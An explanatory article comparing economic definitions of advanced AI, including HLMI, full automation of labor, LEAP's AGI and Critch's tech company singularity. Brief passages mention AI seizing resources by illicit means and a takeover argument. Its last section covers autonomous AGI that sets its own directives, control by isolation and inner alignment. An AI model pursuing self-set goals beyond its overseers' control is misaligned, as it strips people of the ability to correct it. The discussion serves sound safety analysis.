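# High-level machine intelligence and the tech company singularity: defining transformative AI in economic terms

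## What an economic definition of advanced AI has to specify

Economic definitions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) identify a future stage of the technology by its economic capabilities or effects. Some specify the work that machines could do better and more cheaply than people. Others specify what one company could achieve with such machines, or how a country's output or a developer's profits would change. Forecasters estimate when these definitions will be met, and governments and companies use the estimates in their planning.

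Forecasts for advanced AI differ by decades depending on how it is defined. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round, from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the researchers' combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, by 2042. For full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation instead of every task, the forecast reaches 50% only in 2098. Some researchers think that advanced AI has already arrived. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that "artificial general intelligence" exists today,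 according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll.

Much of this spread would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because the forecasts concern different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, imagine a computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both may be right, because the scientist is thinking of a system working inside the company that built it and the economist is thinking of employment figures.

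Some of the disagreement is real, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organization, often reach very different conclusions. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report on a survey by the AI company Anthropic, in which 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups were judging the same event by the same date, so differing definitions can explain little of the gap. Another result is harder to interpret. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. Each respondent was judging a different job, so part of the difference may come from the jobs themselves.

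### From human-level intelligence to economic tests

Older terms compare machines with human minds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI whose cognitive abilities are as general as a human's, but writers set the bar in different places, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition used. "Human-level AI" is even vaguer. AI Impacts (2014) lists what the phrase leaves open, including which human characteristics a machine must reproduce. People commonly mean the economically valuable skills, sometimes only a narrower ability such as doing AI research, and rarely physical appearance.

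Machines also need not have the same mix of skills as humans. If a machine must be at least as good as a person at every skill, then by the time it masters the last one it will probably be far better than a person at many of the others, and "human-level" will describe it poorly. Requiring only that the machine be as valuable as a person overall could be too loose, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker. AI Impacts points out that a microscope might count as superhuman by that standard.

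The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, makes a related objection to testing AI with exams designed for people. The designers of such exams assume that candidates share the basic features of human intelligence. New technology also often transforms a whole process instead of taking over the tasks people did within it, so a measure of human-level ability may not indicate how many workers a machine replaces.

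In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" of whether AI programs can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists this among several practical tests and rates it as more demanding than one in which a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. According to Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. Jobs have a practical advantage over mental faculties as a measure, because employers already judge whether the work is good enough and what it is worth.

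Others defined advanced AI in economic terms because they cared more about its consequences than its resemblance to humans. Karnofsky (2016) wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker deciding how much attention AI deserved. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do this while lacking many human abilities, for instance by reading the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as the industrial revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, describes the term's growing use among scholars and supports it on the grounds that "human-level AI", HLMI and AGI all imply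 that the most worrying systems are the human-like or very general ones.

Karnofsky acknowledges that his broad definition leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a list of more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough to meet it. One is that AI can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages in 2016.

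### The choices, with a waiter as the example

Nobody can check a claim that AI can now replace waiters until the person making it specifies what the machine must do, how well, at what price and with whose help.

An economic definition of advanced AI first has to specify whether it applies to tasks, occupations, firms or the whole economy. A task is a single piece of work, such as taking an order or splitting a bill, and an occupation is the bundle of tasks that make up a kind of job. Researchers often start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from it for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Having a machine for each of a waiter's tasks may still not be enough to replace the waiter, who has to notice in the middle of a rush that table six needs the bill and table nine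 is about to leave. A test at the level of the firm could be whether AI can open and run a successful restaurant, including managing its lease, suppliers and prices. For the whole economy, the measure is how fast output grows, rather than whether AI can do a particular job.

The scope of work that a definition covers matters at least as much. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, practised forecasters and the public, uses a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work in primarily non-physical occupations. Waiting tables is mostly physical, so AGI in this sense could arrive before any machine can do that job. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AGI exists and, if they do, expected it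 in 2050. HLMI includes physical work, yet the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected it in 2042. The narrower scope evidently did not lead the LEAP experts to an earlier date, though different people answered the two surveys.

A definition must specify how much of the work the machine has to do. HLMI requires every task, LEAP requires at least 90% of those in scope, and Karnofsky's employment test requires a majority of jobs or wages. AI Impacts considers requiring every economically useful skill too high a bar for what most people want to know, since a few missing skills would make little difference. Whether that is true depends on which skills are missing. If a waiter's job consists of twenty tasks and a machine can do all but carrying plates and clearing tables, which take up half of every shift, it can do 90% of the tasks but the restaurant still needs half its waiters. One can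 therefore infer little about employment from a percentage of tasks without knowing whether the tasks are counted equally or weighted by hours or by pay, as Karnofsky does when he refers to the share of world wages.

A definition that compares AI with humans has to specify how skilled the humans are and which year's performance counts. An older definition of HLMI, which Karnofsky quotes, refers to "a typical human", while LEAP's refers to a professional at the 90th percentile. LEAP also fixes the comparison at 2025 performance, much as Karnofsky fixed his list of jobs at 2016. Without a fixed year, the standard changes as workers who use AI get better at their jobs and some of the jobs change into others.

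Even with a fixed human for comparison, a test that requires machines to do the work "better" can mislead. AI Impacts imagines machines that displace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. Those machines would fail the test even though all the hairdressers were out of work. If the test instead counts anything buyers prefer as success, many existing machines pass, which nobody intended. Mertens and colleagues use a lower bar for some of their projections, work of "minimally sufficient quality". That is closer to what many employers pay for, and a machine will reach it sooner than it reaches the level of a top professional.

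An economic definition also has to specify how much the AI can cost. An AI that did everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense, but too expensive for a restaurant to use. AI Impacts sees a use both for a definition that ignores cost and for one that requires the AI to be about as cheap as a worker. The first is enough for asking how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might seize resources by illicit means. The second is needed for questions about wages and growth, because those effects depend on cost. If a waiter costs $20 an hour, HLMI requires a machine that costs less than that, and Karnofsky's test requires one that costs about as much. LEAP allows running costs of up to five times the cost of the human labor, which would be $100 an hour if its definition covered waiters, and few restaurants would pay that. A system could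 qualify as AGI for LEAP well before it made sense for most employers to buy it, although a bank might pay five times an analyst's salary for work that takes minutes instead of weeks.

An economic definition also has to specify whether people may help the AI. Suppose one person in a control room watches over twenty robot waiters and takes over whenever one gets stuck. Most of the waiters' jobs have gone, but the robots would not count under HLMI or Karnofsky's test because they do not work unaided. Karnofsky adds that an AI able to do science without people will not necessarily work without them, because scientists and machines together may well be faster.

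### Feasibility and adoption

A technology is feasible once someone could build and run it, but people may not adopt it until later. A restaurant may keep its waiters for years after a better and cheaper machine becomes possible, because the owner has never heard of it, can't afford to rebuild the dining room, or likes the staff.

Definitions differ in what they require for a task to count as feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, which asked about 39 single tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to, so the machine doesn't have to exist yet. LEAP requires a commercially available system, so someone must have built it and put it on sale, but no one needs to have bought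 it.

Sarma and colleagues divide the period after feasibility into deployment, when companies build a capability into widely used products and workflows, and the onset of social transformation, when its effects begin to appear in productivity, labor markets or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The gaps may well be shorter for AI, since software spreads through existing networks (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and capable systems might help deploy themselves.

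Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for FAOL as well as HLMI, so an occupation counts as soon as machines could be built to do it. The 2098 date for FAOL is therefore not a forecast of when the last worker will leave the last job, and its lateness needs an explanation other than slow adoption. Even specialists confuse feasibility with adoption, as Sarma and colleagues do when they summarize FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

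Diners who prefer a human waiter are a harder case than an owner who is slow to adopt machines. The definition of HLMI excludes any aspect of a task in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and gives jury service as the example. AI Impacts treats the preference as a minor matter if only a few customers hold it. If most of them do, excluding it removes much of what the restaurant sells. Machines could then satisfy the definition while waiters kept their jobs indefinitely, not just until adoption caught up.

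### The definitions in use

Three of the definitions above settle the choices as follows.

| Choice | HLMI | Karnofsky's employment test | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Task | Tasks, weighted by jobs or wages | Tasks within each occupation |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Feasibility | On sale, though not necessarily in use |
| Scope | All work | All paid work as of 2016 | Non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations |
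| Threshold | Every task | Most full-time jobs, or over half of wages | At least 90% of tasks in every such occupation |
| Human comparator | Human workers, level unstated | Unstated | 90th-percentile professional, 2025 performance |
| Cost | Below that of workers | In the same range as workers | Up to five times that of workers |
| Human help | None | None | Unstated |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are both defined by the work machines can do, HLMI by task and FAOL by occupation. The tech company singularity, which Andrew Critch proposed in a 2022 post, is the point at which a technology company becomes able to lead essentially any industry with about a year of effort, if its board and chief executive choose to. Other definitions set the threshold at a sharp acceleration of economic output, or at an amount of money that AI systems earn, or could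 earn, for their developer.

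## High-level machine intelligence: machines that beat human workers at every task

AI Impacts asks researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues write that HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption.

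Another randomly chosen group of respondents answers a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead, with the same two instructions. FAOL arrives when, for every occupation, unaided "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. Here, "the task" means the whole occupation.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, originally meant "task" to be just as broad in the HLMI question, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee. If an occupation is one complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and HLMI cannot come before FAOL. Yet respondents date FAOL decades after HLMI, so many of them probably read "task" more narrowly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) follows the intended meaning and treats the two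 questions as two ways of asking about one event. He pools the answers, though he is only moderately confident that this is an improvement.

### What each phrase requires

"Unaided" applies only to the machines. An accountant can use a spreadsheet, and perhaps an AI assistant, but the machine must work without an accountant's help. If an accountant and the machine together do better work than the machine alone, HLMI has not been reached. The survey doesn't define what counts as aid. Taking over when the machine gets stuck clearly counts, but telling it what to do presumably doesn't, since employers also tell people what to do.

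The definition uses the plural "machines" and doesn't require one system to do everything. Thousands of specialised machines, each good at one thing, would satisfy it just as well as a single general machine.

The definition doesn't list the tasks that "every task" covers. The comparison with "human workers" suggests paid work, but the definition doesn't explicitly limit tasks to that. The post by the former AI Impacts employee describes two ways in which respondents might have narrowed the phrase. They may have thought only of mental tasks, while picturing occupations as physical too. Or they may have assumed that tasks are well specified, while occupations also include responsibilities too vague to be called tasks. For example, a hospital manager can delegate the drafting of a rota but remains responsible for noticing that the night shift is close to quitting.

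Taken literally, "every task" includes the decisions made at the top of an organisation. A commenter on the post argues that automating all tasks would mean automating managerial, political and strategic decisions, and so would amount to an AI takeover. That follows only if people hand those decisions over to machines. HLMI could exist, with machines better than any chief executive at running a company, while every company still had a human chief executive.

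A machine fails the "better and more cheaply" test if it is better than human workers but more expensive, or cheaper but slightly worse. It is less clear which humans the machine must outperform. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, which reports a survey of the American public by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, takes the ESPAI definition to mean better than all humans. But a respondent could equally have imagined the average worker in each job, and in surgery or mathematics the best workers are much better than the average.

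The definition also doesn't specify which costs count. Suppose workers perform a rare repair 500 times a year at $160 of labor each time, or $80,000 a year in total. A machine that costs $2 million to develop and almost nothing to run is cheaper than the workers if only running costs count, but far too expensive if this repair has to cover the development cost. Since "every task" includes rare ones, meeting the definition depends heavily on whether machines can learn new tasks without a costly project for each one.

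The exclusion for human advantages covers only aspects of tasks, not whole tasks. Humans have an advantage in being accepted as jurors, so respondents can ignore acceptance, but on a strict reading machines still have to weigh the evidence better than human jurors do. Likewise, a therapist's clients may prefer a human. Respondents can ignore that preference, but machines still have to listen and give advice better than human therapists do.

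For the survey's single tasks, such as folding laundry or installing the wiring in a house, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task within a year. This definition has no general cost test, so laundry folding could count as feasible even if the robot cost far more than a laundry worker.

Neither the HLMI question nor the FAOL question repeats the one-year limit. A respondent who assumed it still applied would have to decide whether it covered each task separately or all tasks together, since a lab that could automate any one of a thousand tasks within a year might not be able to automate all thousand in that year. The definitions also differ slightly in that HLMI refers to what machines "can" accomplish, which suggests machines that exist, whereas FAOL refers to machines that "could be built".

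### The cost test with numbers

Suppose a company pays $160 for the labor that goes into a market summary. An AI system can attempt the summary for $12. An employee then spends $20 worth of time checking the attempt, and 60% of attempts pass. If every attempt has the same independent chance of passing, the company needs 1/0.6 attempts, or about 1.67, for each summary it can use. An accepted summary therefore costs

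(12 + 20) / 0.6 = $53.33,

a third of what the human work costs. The system would remain cheaper until the pass rate fell to 20%, where the cost reaches $160.

So the system meets the cost test but not the definition of HLMI, because an employee has to pick out the attempts that are fit to use. This check is much of what makes the product reliable. Without it, the company would pay $12 a summary and four in ten would be unusable, so the system would not be doing the task "better" than human workers. Managers check people's work too, but where that check is a formality, the summary is still the analyst's own work. If a second AI system could do the checking equally well for $20, the cost would still be $53.33 and the work would be unaided.

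The assumption that attempts are independent matters a good deal, because the system might fail on the same 40% of summaries however often it tries, if they need knowledge it lacks. The company would then pay $32 for the first attempt and its check, and another $160 for a person in 40% of cases, which averages 32 + 0.4 × 160 = $96. It would still save money, but machines could not produce those summaries at any price, so they would meet neither the "every task" condition nor the "unaided" one.

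A different system might need no checking and write better summaries than any analyst, but cost $800 per run. It fails HLMI's cost test by $640 but passes that of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose limit of five times the human cost is exactly $800. LEAP's limit also applies only to inference cost, the cost of running a trained model. In the first example, LEAP would leave out the employee's $20 and count only $12/0.6 = $20 for each accepted summary.

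### How the wording changed

Nilsson's employment test of 2005 is an early version of the same idea. His examples, which Foresight Institute quotes, come from a list of job classifications and include roofer's helper, paralegal, home health aide, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. Machines would have to perform such jobs "acceptably", but not better or more cheaply than people.

Nilsson also made a weaker claim in the same year, that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes this as a practical goal for the field. Nilsson wanted to reach it with general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, not with a special-purpose machine for each. The definition of HLMI doesn't include this preference, so it can count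 progress made with special-purpose machines, which Nilsson argued against pursuing.

The term comes from a questionnaire that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they wanted a definition based on what machines can do, and that they avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provoked resistance. They also wanted a new name because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have associated the survey with particular groups. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human".

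Both halves of that definition were unclear. One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify what "most" meant, since it could mean most professions or the professions that most working people do. In an economy with ten professions, two of which employ 70% of all workers, machines that master the other eight can do most professions, but those eight employ only 30% of workers. The definition also sets no limit on cost, so a machine that could do a clerk's job would count even if it cost far more than the clerk.

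The 2016 survey kept the name but made the definition stricter. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) write in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's but required machines to be better than humans, at all tasks, and more cost-effective. They note that surveys with the easier definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

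They did not apply this reasoning consistently. The same paper describes a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh as asking an almost identical question, and cites its similar results as a sign that the forecasts are robust. But Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reused Müller and Bostrom's wording, which asks about doing most professions at least as well as a typical human. Researchers therefore gave similar dates for a much easier threshold. The two surveys reached different people, so the similarity proves little by itself, but it is at least as good evidence that respondents overlook the exact wording as that their views are robust.

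Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2,000 Americans, published by GovAI, asked when machines will be able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each. "Almost all" means that HLMI could arrive while machines still fall short on a few tasks. "Today" fixes both the list of tasks and the people whom machines must beat. The median human cannot remove an appendix or file a patent, so this is a low standard for skilled work. If the median is taken over everyone, a machine could beat it at surgery and still be worse than every surgeon. This definition also has no cost requirement.

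Zhang and Dafoe also told respondents to ignore tasks that are legally or culturally restricted to humans. This exclusion is broader than ESPAI's. If only licensed doctors may legally prescribe a drug, Zhang and Dafoe's definition leaves out prescribing, so machines need not be able to do it. ESPAI disregards legal barriers to adoption but still counts the task, so machines must be able to prescribe better than doctors. A 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), kept "almost all economically relevant tasks" and made explicit that machines need only do them collectively.

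The question *In what year will there will be High Level Machine Intelligence*, contributed to the forecasting platform Metaculus by the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, returns to the stricter ESPAI wording but adds the word "cognitive". Machines must do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". This excludes the work of a roofer's helper and most of a waiter's, so the definition requires no progress in robotics. Many jobs, however, mix cognitive and physical tasks. A surgeon's decision about where to cut is cognitive, but making the cut is physical, so a machine that could advise surgeons perfectly would satisfy the definition for surgery even if it could not operate.

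The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP uses the term AGI instead of HLMI. Besides the cost limit, its definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. This scope is narrower than that of Metaculus's definition. For example, LEAP's definition excludes a plumber's invoices, even though writing an invoice is cognitive work, because plumbing is a mostly physical occupation.

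LEAP settles its question by agreement among most of the panel, whereas the ESPAI question has no such procedure. LEAP's result therefore depends partly on how panelists read the criteria, and it is easy to read them loosely. For example, in a footnote to its own announcement, the institute shortens the definition to "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which raises the standard of skill and makes the share of tasks vaguer.

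Four imagined states of technology show where these wordings disagree. In each, one company sells a single system that works without human help.

| What the system can do | Müller and Bostrom | HLMI (ESPAI) | GovAI | Metaculus | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-physical work, better than top professionals and for less, but no physical work | Depends on "most" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
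| All work, better than top professionals, at three times the human cost | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| All work, exactly as well as an average worker in each job, at half the cost | Yes | No | Depends on whose median | No | No |
| All work, better than top professionals and for less, except one of the hundred tasks in one desk job | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

HLMI has not arrived in any of the four cases, though each would have an enormous economic effect. The third would probably put more people out of work than the second, but only the second meets LEAP's definition, because its requirements are strict on skill and lenient on price.

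### The case for the ESPAI wording

In 2017, Grace and her colleagues justified their choice of definition by the consequences of machines meeting it. If machines can do all tasks more cost-effectively than people, employers no longer have an economic reason to hire people for what they can do, and most people live on their wages. A machine's exam score or ability to hold a convincing conversation does not bear on wages as directly. The definition also requires no theory of intelligence, and it applies regardless of how the machines work or whether they resemble people.

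The definition also leaves out some things that AI researchers know little about. Suppose one country bans driverless trucks and its neighbour allows them. Driverless trucks may become common decades earlier in one than in the other, and forecasting when requires predicting elections and union negotiations. But machines become able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people at about the same time in both. The survey also sets aside the intrinsic advantages of being human, so respondents don't have to guess whether people in 2060 will mind having a robot as a priest. Anyone forecasting actual employment has to add those guesses back, but can then see which part of the forecast is technical and which part is social.

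High-level machine intelligence is also the only economic definition of advanced AI that has been put to thousands of researchers over eight years. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, says that the questions have stayed almost identical from round to round, apart from new questions and minor edits to task descriptions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contrasts this with the 2019 survey, whose organisers reworded many questions. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round used the same definition. Changes in wording therefore don't explain why the forecasts moved between rounds.

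The guide adds that AI Impacts tested questions on people who explained aloud what they thought each one meant. This should have caught the worst misunderstandings, although respondents' interpretations of "task" and "occupation" evidently still differed. The same words can also come to mean something different over time. A researcher reading "unaided machines" may have thought of factory robots in 2016 and of a language model with a web browser in 2024.

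### One stubborn task

HLMI has not arrived if human workers are still better than machines at even one task. Machines might outperform people at medicine, law, construction and scientific research, but if perfumers were still slightly better at judging a scent, machines would not yet have reached HLMI. A government that waited for HLMI before acting would therefore act far too late.

Nilsson expected a similar complaint from some of his colleagues, that nobody will ever automate all those jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI must too. This answers anyone who wants to call an AI "human-level" when it does less than humans do. It doesn't answer the complaint about the perfumer, which is that the threshold would be reached too late to be useful, because that can be true even when a definition fits its name.

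Replacing "every" with "almost all" requires deciding how many exceptions to allow and how to weight them, a question Müller and Bostrom regretted leaving open. LEAP sets the share of tasks at 90%, but requires that share in every non-physical occupation. If machines can do only 85% of the tasks in one small profession, such as court interpreting, LEAP's AGI has not arrived either.

Requiring machines to beat people at "every" task at least avoids having to weight the tasks. The last exceptions can also matter, because a remaining task that production depends on can limit output and keep people in work. Whether an exception has this effect depends on the economy, but a perfumer's sense of smell and the operation of power stations count equally under the definition. HLMI is therefore best read as an upper bound. Once it arrives, people no longer have an advantage at any task, apart from the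 advantages of being human that the definition excludes. Until then, we can conclude very little from its absence about how much work machines can do.

A related problem is that nobody could ever confirm that machines can do every task better than human workers. There is always another task to try, and a single failure would refute the claim. This matters less for a survey than for a law or a contract, because respondents only have to imagine machines reaching that point.

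### Wages that move

Whether a machine works "more cheaply than human workers" depends on what those workers charge, which machines will affect. When the system in the example starts producing market summaries for $53, analysts may lower their rates. If some of them accept $40 a summary, the machine is no longer cheaper and the task no longer meets the definition, even though the machine is as good as before.

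Economic theory gives a reason to expect this problem to last. Foresight Institute points to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two parties gain from trade even when one is more productive at everything, if their relative strengths differ. Suppose an hour of machine time costs $40 and yields ten reports or four haircuts, while an hour of a person's time yields one report or two haircuts. The machine produces a report for $4 and a haircut for $10. At a wage of $25 an hour, a person's report costs $25 and their haircut $12.50, so the machine is cheaper at both and meets the cost test. If people who have lost their jobs will work for $18 an hour, their haircuts cost $9, which is less than the machine's, and the machine no longer meets the test. As long as wages can keep falling, people can always find some task they do more cheaply than machines.

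In practice, wages can fall only so far. If the price of machine time in the example drops from $40 an hour to $4, the machine's haircut costs $1, and a person would have to work for less than $2 an hour to undercut it. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Foresight Institute, says many technologists expect machines to do almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage. A cost test that used the subsistence wage as its limit would be harder to pass, but would no longer depend on how desperate the competing workers are.

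A simpler solution is to hold wages at their level before the machines spread, adjusted for inflation. Most respondents probably do this without thinking about it. LEAP fixes human performance at 2025 but doesn't specify a date for the cost of "equivalent human labor." Because it allows a machine to cost up to five times as much as that labor, a machine that had matched human workers on cost would fail the test only if wages then fell by more than four fifths.

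### Tasks that change

The ESPAI definition does not specify whether its tasks are those people do today or those they will do later, and people's work will change as machines improve. Walsh expects automation to create occupations that require different skills, so taxi and truck drivers will need to learn something besides driving. If new human work keeps appearing, machines will also have to beat people at the new tasks to meet the "every task" standard.

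Zhang and Dafoe's "today" keeps the list of tasks from changing, but it creates another problem. A list fixed in 1900 would have been full of tasks like ploughing, setting type by hand and carrying coal. Machines could by now have taken over most of those tasks, and we would learn little from that about present-day employment. The longer the forecast, the more a fixed list measures the automation of jobs that few people still hold.

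Without a date fixing which tasks count, the definition is harder to satisfy but means more. Machines that can do every task, including those people have yet to think of, leave displaced workers no new occupations except those that depend on being human. This sets HLMI apart from earlier waves of automation, in which people found other work. The definition also cannot be reduced to a checklist, because it depends on how quickly machines can learn a job that did not exist the year before.

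Some tasks disappear without any machine performing them. Street lighting is an example of the change to a whole process that Davis describes. Electric lamps made it unnecessary to climb a ladder and light each gas lamp. Machines still cannot do that well, but they long ago took over the broader task of having the street lit by evening. The definition only makes sense if one describes tasks by their results, as a buyer would. The same approach suits whole businesses, whose customers care even less about how the work inside is divided.

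## The tech company singularity: a company that could lead any industry

In a short 2022 post, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a test for companies instead of machines. Critch calls a tech company fully general if it could become "a world-leader in essentially any industry sector" after about one year of effort, provided its board and chief executive agree to try. The tech company singularity is a technology company's transition into a fully general one. Little has been written about the idea beyond this post and the comments under it on two online forums.

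Critch contrasts a company's ability to do anything another company can do with an AI system's ability to do anything a human can do. He defines such a company without mentioning AI. He expected AI to make the company possible, but one that gained that ability through good management and a lot of money would also meet the definition.

### What the definition requires

Critch gives no measure of a "world-leader". The term could mean the company with the highest sales, the highest profits or the best product, and "a" world leader suggests that being among the top few is enough. In an industry with few producers, such as large passenger aircraft, people would mostly agree on who the leaders are. In hairdressing, the largest chain in the world might cut a tiny fraction of the world's hair, so leading the industry would mean little.

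"Essentially any industry sector" most naturally means any one sector the company picks, not all of them together. A company with enough money and managers to take over either shipping or banking, but not both, would qualify. "Essentially" also allows exceptions, with no stated limit on their number or size.

The year starts when the board and chief executive agree. Critch explained in a reply to a commenter that if the employees refuse and the attempt fails, the company has failed to carry out its choice. A company therefore needs its staff's cooperation to qualify, which may be easier to get if machines do most of the work. Years of preparation before the vote could help a company enter one industry, but hardly any company could prepare for all of them, so the one-year limit tests general ability. The limit is severe for anything slow to build. If a new mine takes eight years to open, even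 a perfectly managed company can't get ore from it in the first year.

A company qualifies if it has the ability, even if it doesn't use it. Critch gives heavy regulatory scrutiny and risks to public health and safety as examples of reasons to hold back. The survey similarly defines a "feasible" task by what a leading lab could do within a year if it chose. Because a company doesn't have to use the ability, a tech company singularity could happen without visibly changing any industry. Outsiders would have to infer the ability from indirect evidence, while the company would have reason to exaggerate it to investors and play it down to competition authorities.

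The definition is unclear about how government restrictions count. A company that stays out of banking to avoid regulators still qualifies, but one that couldn't get a banking licence if it applied arguably does not.

### Two singularities and two kinds of AGI

Critch's "tech company singularity" concerns the range of things a company can do, whereas "singularity" usually refers to the speed of progress. A company could become fully general while AI progress was slowing down. AISafety.info, an educational site, describes the singularity as a hypothetical time when progress becomes extremely fast and radically changes the world, and says AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much. Leaders of AI companies do use it, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), to mean the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

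Critch also defines an "AI singularity", the transition from having only narrow AI to having AGI, meaning AI with cognitive capabilities that fully generalize those of humans. He distinguishes this from autonomous AGI (AAGI), an artificial agent that can do essentially anything a human can do, at least as quickly, once it has chosen to. The definition of AAGI closely resembles that of the fully general tech company, but a company acts on a decision by its board and chief executive, whereas an AAGI acts on a directive it has set for itself. Critch considers AAGI unsafe but thinks AGI without this autonomy could be safe.

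Two commenters questioned the distinction. One asked whether Critch believed that people could safely control an AGI, for instance by isolating it from the outside world, but that it would be unsafe if it pursued the same objectives autonomously. The other argued that an AGI would become an AAGI by default unless its developers solved "inner alignment", which means making the goals a system acquires in training match the intended ones. Neither comment has a visible reply from Critch. The second objection is more serious, because a company cannot rely on AGI to make it fully general if the AGI is liable to start setting its own directives.

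### Before AGI or after it

Critch wanted to forecast an event that people could influence. A company's board, investors, regulators and the scientists it hopes to hire can all affect what it builds, whereas people have far fewer ways to influence an AI system that sets its own directives. The event could also happen before AGI, because the definition counts everything the company has, including its people. For example, a company whose AI systems are excellent at design, planning and purchasing but unreliable in unfamiliar situations might be able to lead any industry if it had 50,000 capable employees to cover those weaknesses.

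Critch describes three ways in which events could go if a company becomes fully general before AGI, and one if it does so afterwards.

| Order | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | Supports regulation and helps make it possible | No AAGI |
| Before AGI | Keeps building useful, controllable products | AGI, but not AAGI |
| Before AGI | Allows experiments that train agents to fight and outthink each other to survive | AAGI |
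| After AGI | Develops safe AGI, but not AAGI, and becomes fully general with its help | A fully general company with safe AGI |

Critch called the first two humanity's best chance of survival. He gave Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as examples of useful products, and hoped that companies would build a comprehensive set of such services instead of an autonomous agent. It is also possible that no company becomes fully general, because unsafe AGI destroys the company or the world first. Critch expected a tech company singularity between 2027 and 2033. He saw "some chance" that the first one would come before AGI, but didn't quantify it.

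The third row of the table shows that a tech company singularity would settle little by itself, since the same ability could help a company prevent AAGI or create it. The post doesn't explain how a company's position in mining or banking would help it get AI regulation passed, though presumably it would be largely through wealth and political influence. Critch's case for the safer paths rests mainly on commercial interest, because a company has little use for an agent that nobody can control.

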